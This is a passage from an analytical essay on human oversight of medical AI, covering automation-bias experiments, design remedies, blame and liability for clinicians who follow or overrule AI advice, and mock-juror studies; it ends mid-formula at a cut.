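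To resist the anchor, the nurse has to check the output, which takes time. She would need to question the woman, take her pulse and perhaps ask for an electrocardiogram. People defer to an algorithm more readily when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *Novelty to necessity*, Beltrani, Giannini and colleagues (2026) describe a "review burden", the mental effort of verifying a language model's output, which often cancels out the time the model saves. Many physicians try such tools briefly and give them up. A nurse cannot give up software that her hospital has built into the queue, but she can save effort by checking less. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price expects medical schools to remedy clinicians' ignorance of AI over time, but he thinks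 automation bias will persist. He also thinks that rushed working conditions, which are worst in poorly funded settings, leave clinicians little room for oversight.

Vigilance also drops when errors are rare. With the same invented figures of one dangerous underranking in 2,000 and 200 rankings a shift, the nurse will meet such an error about once in ten shifts. If a proper check takes one minute, she must do more than 33 hours of checking for each error, and nearly all of those checks will confirm that the software was right. Few people stay alert under those conditions. More accurate software makes the problem worse, because she gets less practice at finding errors and has more reason to expect none.

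### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.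 The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information has this effect, whether or not it comes from an AI. This is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias. Showing that physicians defer to machines in particular would have required a group that received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the difference may have arisen because the second group missed out on help, rather than because the wrong advice harmed it. But the objection does little to defend human-in-the-loop rules, which rely on physicians to filter out errors. The physicians in this trial had both time and training, and they still let many errors through.

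Other experiments do separate the harm of wrong advice from the absence of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the participants' baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, so experience helped but fell far short of solving the problem. A product in use would probably make errors much less often, and if rarity lowers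 vigilance, those errors may be harder to catch than the ones in this experiment.

Schlicker and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that got worse during the experiment. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others first gave their own answer, which they could then revise.

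The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block onward they did better than the AI alone, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than people working unaided. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's classification, initial answers stayed about as good throughout the session, but only 52% of final answers in the last block were correct, so some participants must have dropped a right answer when the AI disagreed. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system.

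A malfunction that makes every answer wrong is unusual, and a subtler one would probably be harder to notice. But the participants had only a recording to judge from, whereas a triage nurse can look at the patient.

Some evidence from ordinary practice also suggests that clinicians do not simply copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about everyday copying, but it does not show how the physicians would have responded to a dangerous mistake.

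### Whether better design helps

Making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's, a form of *cognitive forcing*, did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, the group that had to answer first did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer from the start (52% against 65%). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions an earlier trial of cognitive forcing among medical students, which also failed to reduce diagnostic error.

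Explanations have a mixed record in helping clinicians catch an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI helping them had a systematic bias. Explanations in the form of images did not significantly protect them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, warns that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones. The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The step-by-step reasoning may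 have helped because it gave the radiologists specific claims to check against the scan.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test a way of directing physicians' attention. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The group with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

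The nudges worked partly because other machines had already looked for the error. That is a sensible use of machines, but it changes what the physician contributes, because she now relies on the traffic light to know where to be careful. If all the models miss the same unusual heart attack, the light will be green and she may check even less than before. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first. So if the nurse and the software have both learned to associate heart attacks with chest pain, having both assess the woman adds little.

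People might also improve with feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies of people working with AI and criticises most of them for giving participants no feedback from which to learn when to trust the machine. Emergency staff often lack such feedback too, because they rarely follow patients after they leave the department. But the feedback has to be clear. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested doctors with a fictitious disease and an AI that wrongly sorted patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less so. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it did nothing for either, according to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). The doctors saw the results and still misjudged the treatment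 in line with the AI's labels, much as lay people had in an earlier study.

### When clinicians overrule correct advice

A clinician who distrusts the machine can harm patients too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, either with a language model and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained very little of its potential benefit.

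*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tracked what clinicians did when an AI disagreed with them, which happened in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 cases and rejected it in 104, but only 33 of the rejections led to a correct diagnosis. Junior residents did worst, with 8 correct out of 48. Still, clinicians caught an AI error in each of those 33 cases, and they accepted only 16 wrong diagnoses among the disagreements. They were therefore fairly good at catching errors when their own view differed from the AI's, but they also made many needless rejections.

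The type of system also affects how often clinicians reject good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model whose tool use physicians could verify with the same model without tools. Physicians distrusted 4.6% of correct outputs when the model used tools and 52.9% when it didn't. They trusted wrong outputs at similar rates, 23.9% and 27.4%. The study counted an output as trusted only if the physician gave it the highest of three reliance ranks, so some of this "distrust" may have been a mild preference for something else. Even so, the tools seem to have helped physicians accept good advice more than they helped them notice bad advice.

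In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, putting a physician in or on the loop to correct it is likely to make care worse (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They cited a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that people who were better than the AI improved with its help, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. They also cited a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. They blame experts' tendency to distrust algorithms and the loss of skill among doctors who rely on them. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have business interests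 in medical AI.

Strong and colleagues found that most of the 140 studies they reviewed reported benefits for teams of people and AI. The two reviews need not conflict, because a team can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The comparison with the AI is the relevant one when a hospital decides whether a person must approve what the machine does, but defenders of human-in-the-loop rules tend to compare the team with the clinician.

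Neither comparison shows how a nurse should use her override button. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her checks catch 80% of dangerous underrankings and raise a false alarm for 2% of the rankings that are fine. If one patient in 2,000 is dangerously underranked, then for every 2,000 patients she will rightly move forward 0.8 on average and wrongly move forward 40. Fewer than one in 50 of her overrides will be correct. Her colleagues may tell her to trust the software, and after a few months she may agree with them. But moving a patient forward unnecessarily delays other people only briefly, while missing a heart attack can be fatal, so these overrides could still be worth making. The fact that most overrides are mistaken is therefore not enough reason for managers to forbid them.

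### Whether a common mistake is blameworthy

A high failure rate excuses clinicians who miss a machine's error only if it shows that the error is hard to catch even with proper effort. If most competent clinicians making that effort would have missed it, it seems unfair to blame the one who happened to be on duty. But a mistake can also be common because many people are careless. If most of the staff on a ward skip washing their hands, each of them is still at fault, because each could easily have washed them.

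The trials are useful here because their participants had good reason to make that effort. They knew that researchers would score their answers, and in Qazi's first trial they had more than twelve minutes per case and had been warned in training that the AI could be wrong. Laziness is therefore unlikely to explain their failures. A triage nurse with fifteen seconds is in a much worse position to catch the AI's errors.

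The trials differ on whether most clinicians would miss the error. The physicians who received flawed advice still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases, assuming they did as well as the comparison group on the three unaltered ones. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, inexperienced readers went wrong about four times out of five when the suggestion was wrong. A nurse's excuse for missing an error is therefore stronger for some tools and some errors than for others, and a hospital cannot assume that "automation bias" is the reason whenever a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion.

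Whether the figure is above or below half also does not settle whether a nurse is to blame. Suppose that 40% of careful nurses would have confirmed the woman's ranking. A nurse who confirmed it is in the minority, but she may have checked just as the other 60% did and missed a clue that they noticed, as all careful people sometimes do. Blaming her requires finding a fault in how she checked, such as skipping the symptoms. A hospital could investigate by giving several of her colleagues the same case, with the same ranking and workload, without telling them how it ended. If many of them confirm the ranking, the hospital has a reason to change the arrangement and little reason to discipline her.

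The nurse accepted a role whose purpose is to catch errors, which obliges her to make full use of the time and information she has. One could object that she should therefore meet a higher standard than someone who merely consults a machine, but accepting the role does not give her an ability that trained physicians lacked under better conditions. She also cannot free herself from anchoring by deciding to, the way she can decide to read the symptoms.

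### Tracing the blame to an earlier choice

A more promising reply is that, although the nurse could not have caught the error when it appeared, somebody may have been able to prevent it earlier. People reason like this about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving and could foresee the danger. Philosophers call this *tracing*. It requires an earlier blameworthy choice by someone who could foresee roughly what might follow.

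A clinician may be to blame for an earlier choice that led to a mistake, such as when a doctor pays for a chatbot herself, ignores warnings that it handles heart problems badly and uses it for a patient with chest pain. The same may be true of a nurse who skips the training that would have taught her about the software's known weaknesses. But using a tool is often reasonable even though it sometimes misleads. In the study of ear disease, AI support corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. A clinician who consults a system like that has made a good choice, and she isn't to blame for that choice if it later leads to a mistake.

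The triage nurse chose even less, because her managers and the developer designed the arrangement. They were better placed than anyone to foresee that she would miss errors under these conditions, especially since researchers have been publishing trials of automation bias for decades. She could have refused to work with the system, but another nurse would probably have taken her place.

The people who develop and run the system are also better placed to find certain errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish *real-time* oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from *systemic* oversight, in which developers or others monitor performance across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. A third layer, *compliance* oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. A year's figures may show that the software ranks women with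 unusual heart attacks too low, a fault that might not be visible in any single case. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability because they can monitor how a system performs over time and in different groups of patients.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to assign qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and give them the authority to intervene, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities.

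Tracing responsibility back does not always identify someone at fault, however. If the managers had good evidence that the arrangement saved lives overall, and staffed it properly, their choice was reasonable too.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

After an accident, people may stop investigating once they reach the person nearest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator, who takes the blame. Elish says this can happen unintentionally or by design.

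One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as planned and a relief valve opened, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. From the other instruments, it looked as if there was too much water, so the operators shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

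Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running. The nurse who was given a summary that left out the woman's arm discomfort is in a similar position, because wrong information led her to a wrong decision. If her hospital dismisses her and leaves the software unchanged, she has served as its moral crumple zone. A nurse who ignored symptoms shown on her screen would not be a moral crumple zone, because she had enough control to deserve blame.

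Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and how officials and the press described them, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. It also points to a danger in using a human in the loop to secure responsibility, which is that the arrangement guarantees somebody will be near the accident to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and creates an illusion of human control. If a nurse's signature satisfies the public, people may ask fewer questions about the software.

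The legal counterpart is the *liability sink*. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians may unfairly absorb legal liability for errors over which they have limited control. This objection about fairness is much the same as the argument about blame. A second objection concerns incentives. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that if clinicians are liable for the outputs, developers have no incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires, and could profit from selling a product with known faults.

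Employers usually pay the compensation when clinicians are negligent. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit can still damage a clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, so the concern about fairness remains. But the argument about incentives is weaker, because a hospital that has to pay for its clinicians' mistakes has a reason to buy software that causes fewer of them, and developers want to sell to hospitals. This pressure is likely to be weak where the hospital cannot tell a software fault from a clinician's lapse.

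### A formal classification of loops

How much a person can do in the loop depends on where her answer enters the process. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the possibilities with a tool from the theory of computation. They model the machine as a program that can pause and put a question to an "oracle", an outside source that returns an answer, and they cast the human as the oracle. A question is a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The human may also stop the program, in which case it produces no result, but the power to stop it does not make a query real. This yields three types of arrangement:

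- In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries. Its result depends only on its input, and the human can let it finish or stop it.
- In an *endpoint action*, the program makes one real query at the end, and the answer is the result. If the software turns a patient's data *x* into a question *h(x)*, and *f* stands for the human's judgement, the result is *f(h(x))*. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.
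- In an *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query and can use each answer in deciding what to do next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions.

The triage nurse could fit any of these types, depending on what her screen lets her do. If she can only confirm or block one ranking, she is doing trivial monitoring, though she is still in the loop in the usual sense. If she can replace the ranking with her own, her decision is an endpoint action. If the software prompted her to enter how the woman looked and whether the woman had pain or discomfort anywhere else, then chose further questions based on her answers, the exchange would be an involved interaction. The discomfort in the woman's left arm would then have had a better chance of affecting the ranking.

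The classification depends on what the nurse's answers could change, regardless of what she does in practice. A nurse who is free to enter her own ranking but confirms two hundred a shift without reading them is still classed as performing endpoint actions. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this difficulty in a legal case about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Its arrangement formally included an endpoint action, but the courts treated it as trivial monitoring. To know which type it has, a hospital would need data on how often nurses change rankings and how often they should have changed them.

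Chiodo and colleagues add five categories of failure, which they developed from ethics consultations with start-ups and compared with the literature. The categories cover the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures. In the triage case, the software may never have learned to recognise unusual heart attacks, rankings may arrive too fast, or the summary may omit a symptom. The nurse may be tired, biased toward the machine or afraid to contradict it, and her employer may have told her to follow it. Only the human failures lie in the nurse herself, and problems in the other four categories can cause some of them. Chiodo and colleagues expect human failures such as fatigue and automation bias to be a particular danger in trivial monitoring. Endpoint actions depend heavily on a clear interface, while in long interactions a large number of questions can hide superficial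 engagement.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the categories to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not classify someone crossing the road there, and it switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. Chiodo and colleagues object that the law held her liable and not the company. The driver shares the blame if she was watching a video, but an employer that asks someone to sit still and stay alert for a rare emergency should expect such lapses.

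As a remedy, they want the law to encourage involved interactions, in which people have more influence and can see more of how a result comes about. They argue that this brings an unavoidable trade-off. As human and machine exchange more questions and answers, there is more information to explain the result, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. With an endpoint action, responsibility is easier to attribute because one person made one decision, though the machine's part of the process remains opaque.

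The claimed trade-off conflates identifying who approved the ranking with judging whether the nurse deserves blame. An endpoint action makes the first easy, but for the second the hospital also needs to know what she could see and how long she had. A record of an involved interaction would contain much of that information. If the software had asked about other discomfort and the nurse had answered "none" without asking the woman, her share of responsibility for the death would be clearer than if she had only pressed "confirm".

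The trade-off may also be avoidable. Chiodo and colleagues say that even a full record may not show how a human's answers affected the result. But a hospital that has kept the record and the same version of the software could rerun the case with a different answer about the woman's discomfort and see whether her ranking rises. This would work less well if the software's later questions depended on that answer, since somebody would have to guess how the nurse would have answered questions she was never asked.

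## How people judge a doctor who follows or overrules AI advice

The woman's family, the hospital and perhaps a jury will form their own view of how much blame the nurse deserves. There are hardly any real verdicts to show what that view might be. Richard Anderson, chief executive of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no lawsuits over AI even though clinicians use it widely, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law and what to do* (2026). Researchers have therefore asked people to judge invented cases. These cases involve doctors, not triage nurses, and in all of them the doctor decides and the AI only advises.

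### Where the colleague's share goes

Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany. The results cover only the 1,653 of 2,376 participants who correctly answered two questions about the case they had read. In each case, a physician examined an image of a patient's breast for a tumour with help from either an AI or a colleague. Krügel and colleagues also varied whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the adviser was right, and whether the physician followed the advice, which made 16 scenarios. In one of them, the adviser overlooks a tumour, the physician follows the advice, and the patient, Maria, misses the treatment she needs. Participants were not told whether she survived.

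Participants rated the physician's moral responsibility for what happened from 0 (none) to 6 (full). On a separate screen, they rated the adviser, the hospital's management, the physician's instructors, the patient, and either the colleague's instructors or the AI's developers, depending on the adviser.

People held the physician slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI (5.22 on average) than when it was a colleague (5.02). The patients interviewed in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* mostly thought of AI systems as tools, which may explain this result. One of them placed responsibility with "the one who is holding the knife in his hands".

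The AI scored 1.78 and the colleague 3.49. The AI's score is well above zero, although many philosophers think it is a mistake to hold software morally responsible for anything. Participants who believed machines might one day become conscious gave the AI higher ratings, but this belief was unrelated to ratings of the colleague.

Krügel and colleagues then added up the ratings of all the humans involved. For wrong diagnoses, the total was 13.70 when an AI advised and 15.77 when a colleague did, a gap of 2.07 points. The total is lower with an AI because the colleague's rating is gone and the other humans' higher ratings only partly replace it, not because the physician is rated more leniently. Averaged over right and wrong diagnoses, removing the colleague takes away 3.49 points. The physician's rating rises by 0.20 and that of the hospital's management by 0.40 (from 2.70 to 3.10), and the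 AI's developers score 0.77 more than the colleague's instructors (2.63 against 1.86). These increases replace 1.37 points and leave a gap of 2.12, close to the gap for wrong diagnoses.

The totals also cover six people when a colleague advises but only five when an AI does. For a wrong diagnosis, the average rating per person is slightly higher with the AI (2.74 against 2.63). Adding the AI's own rating brings the AI condition's total to 15.56, almost the same as the 15.77 with a colleague.

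The shift is clearest when the physician followed wrong advice. A colleague who gave that advice scored 4.66, nearly as much as the physician who took it (4.97), while an AI that gave the same advice scored 2.72. The AI's developers scored 3.56, compared with 1.97 for the colleague's instructors. The hospital's management scored 3.19 when the advice came from the AI and 2.37 when it came from the colleague. These two differences add up to 2.41 points, about half the colleague's score.

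Krügel and colleagues worry that if people assign less responsibility to humans, who can care about patients, those humans may come to tolerate more wrong diagnoses. Their results give little support to this worry about physicians, since participants did not rate the physician more leniently because of the AI. The worry is more plausible for the hospital as a whole, because a department that replaces its second readers with software has one fewer person who would have to face the family after a missed tumour.

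The ratings also count against the strongest version of the moral crumple zone idea, in which people hold only the nearest human responsible, because participants assigned some responsibility to the developers and managers too. But Krügel and colleagues had given them a list of candidates to rate, which someone reading about an accident in a newspaper would not have.

Participants rated the physician about five out of six without knowing whether the tumour was visible on the image or how long the physician had to look at it, though blameworthiness depends on both. People who had heard only the outline of a case would probably give a similar rating to a nurse who confirmed a ranking that no careful colleague would have questioned.

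### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues had members of the public read about a radiologist being sued by a patient or family over a missed abnormality. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people judged a missed brain bleed and 682 a missed cancer. The missed cancer delayed treatment and ended in the patient's death, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

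Each participant read one of five versions. One version mentioned no AI. In two, an AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. One version in each pair also disclosed how often the AI was wrong. Where the AI had missed the abnormality, the disclosed figure was a *false omission rate* of 1%, meaning that one in a hundred scans it labels normal is abnormal. Where the AI had found it, the figure was a *false discovery rate* of 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flags are normal. The table shows the share of participants who sided against the radiologist.

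| Version | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer, patient died |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. An AI that had also missed the abnormality did not significantly reduce that share unless participants knew how rarely it missed anything. Participants were harsher in every version of the fatal case, but that case also involved a different disease and a different scan, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the death.

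Some of the extra harshness is reasonable. A radiologist who has received a correct warning has more reason to look again than one who has received none, and the AI's success is some evidence that the bleed could be seen. But the jurors judged the radiologist knowing that the AI was right this time, which the radiologist couldn't have known. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a much older form of this problem, in which lay people who can see an abnormality once it has been pointed out find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI's flag also points out the abnormality, but does so before the radiologist makes the mistake.

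Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic and nearly infallible, and that the error rates correct this impression. But the 50% figure can also mislead. About half of the AI's flags are false, so radiologists often have to reject them. A flagged scan also has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a very good reason to be careful. Jurors were mistaken if they concluded from the figure that the flag was no better than a coin toss and that the radiologist could ignore it.

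A follow-up study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 kept the AI's answer the same and varied how the radiologist worked. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleed and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

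AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants were told beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in such circumstances. In an early version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did after a double reading. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient over a missed bleed, so the second reading removed roughly all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

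AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. This does not fit the case well, since the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. A simpler explanation is that looking twice seems more careful than looking once. In the double reading, the radiologist also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the study cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of looking twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not examine the reasons for the judgments.

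### Why the studies seem to disagree

Krügel's participants judged a physician who followed an AI's wrong advice about the same as one who overruled its correct advice. Both physicians made the wrong diagnosis, and both scored about five. Bernstein's mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly for going against the AI. In that case, 72.9% found a breach of duty, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed.

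A national difference is a poor explanation here, even though Bernstein's team worked in the United States, because two related studies put a legal question to people in both countries. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500, the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

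Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, members of the German public and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

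Both papers compare accepting a recommendation with rejecting it. But a physician who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose also gives an unusual dose, so the comparison mixes the effect of defying the AI with the effect of departing from normal practice. To separate the two effects, the next table arranges the ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
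|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the physician's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Physicians were therefore judged more favorably for following AI advice to give five times the normal dose than for overruling it to give the standard dose. In the 2023 American sample, the same two effects were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication. The pattern did replicate, but the advantage of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited participants through different companies and worded the question a little differently, so this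 difference is not good evidence that Americans changed their minds in three years.

The German public also rated the physician who gave the standard dose as less reasonable if the AI had advised against it (4.94 versus 5.24). When the dose was unusual, the AI's agreement made almost no difference to the public but mattered more to German physicians. This is relevant because German courts rely on physicians as experts. Germans therefore penalise physicians for disagreeing with an AI in at least some cases, though apparently less than Americans did in 2020.

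The rating scale may explain part of the conflict. The physicians in Krügel's study scored about five on a scale that stops at six, which left little room to rate the physician who overruled good advice much higher. With a yes-or-no verdict, a small change in opinion can tip many undecided jurors at once. Still, physicians who wrongly overruled a colleague scored 5.23 and those who followed a colleague's bad advice scored 4.97, a statistically significant difference, so a strong penalty for overruling an AI would probably have shown up too.

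The two teams also compared different scenarios. Krügel's physician "decided to follow the wrong recommendation", which makes her sound as if she gave up her own judgement. In Bernstein's corresponding version, the AI reached the same result as the radiologist, which may have suggested to jurors that the bleed was hard to see. Only Bernstein's studies include a radiologist who worked without any adviser.

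The most important difference between the studies is probably the question they asked. Krügel's participants rated physicians with an AI adviser above five for moral responsibility even when the diagnosis was correct, and a correct diagnosis gives little reason for blame. They seem to have taken "moral responsibility" to mean that the decision belonged to the physician, whether or not the physician followed the advice. The jurors had to judge whether the radiologist had been careful enough, and ignoring a warning is relevant to that. A person could consistently hold that a doctor is fully responsible for the decision either way and that she was more likely careless if she dismissed a correct alarm. A study that asked the same people both questions about the same case would show whether people hold both views.

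Outside medicine, people also punish those who reject advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could spend points to punish decision-makers who had behaved selfishly or generously. They punished both selfish and generous decision-makers more for going against advice. When decision-makers followed the advice, more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI, as in Krügel's study, where a colleague took on more responsibility than an AI did. The penalty therefore applies to rejecting human advice as well as AI advice, though an AI, unlike most colleagues, leaves a written record of all its advice.

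### Whether the penalty makes doctors defer

If juries punish doctors for overruling an AI, doctors have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. Requiring human approval would then undermine itself, because it relies on doctors' independent judgement while exposing them to a penalty for using it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

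The argument depends on four steps: jurors penalise doctors for disagreeing with the AI, doctors expect this, the expectation changes what they do, and that change makes the human check less valuable. Bernstein's team has measured the first step in hypothetical cases. The other three are mostly inference, although there is some evidence for the third.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what would follow if the first steps were true. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a radiologist, the safe action would be to order more tests and the risky one to declare the scan clear. Let *c₁* be the cost of a needless test and *c₂* the cost of missing a bleed. A radiologist who cares only about the patient should declare the scan clear if the probability of a bleed is no higher than

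*c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)*.

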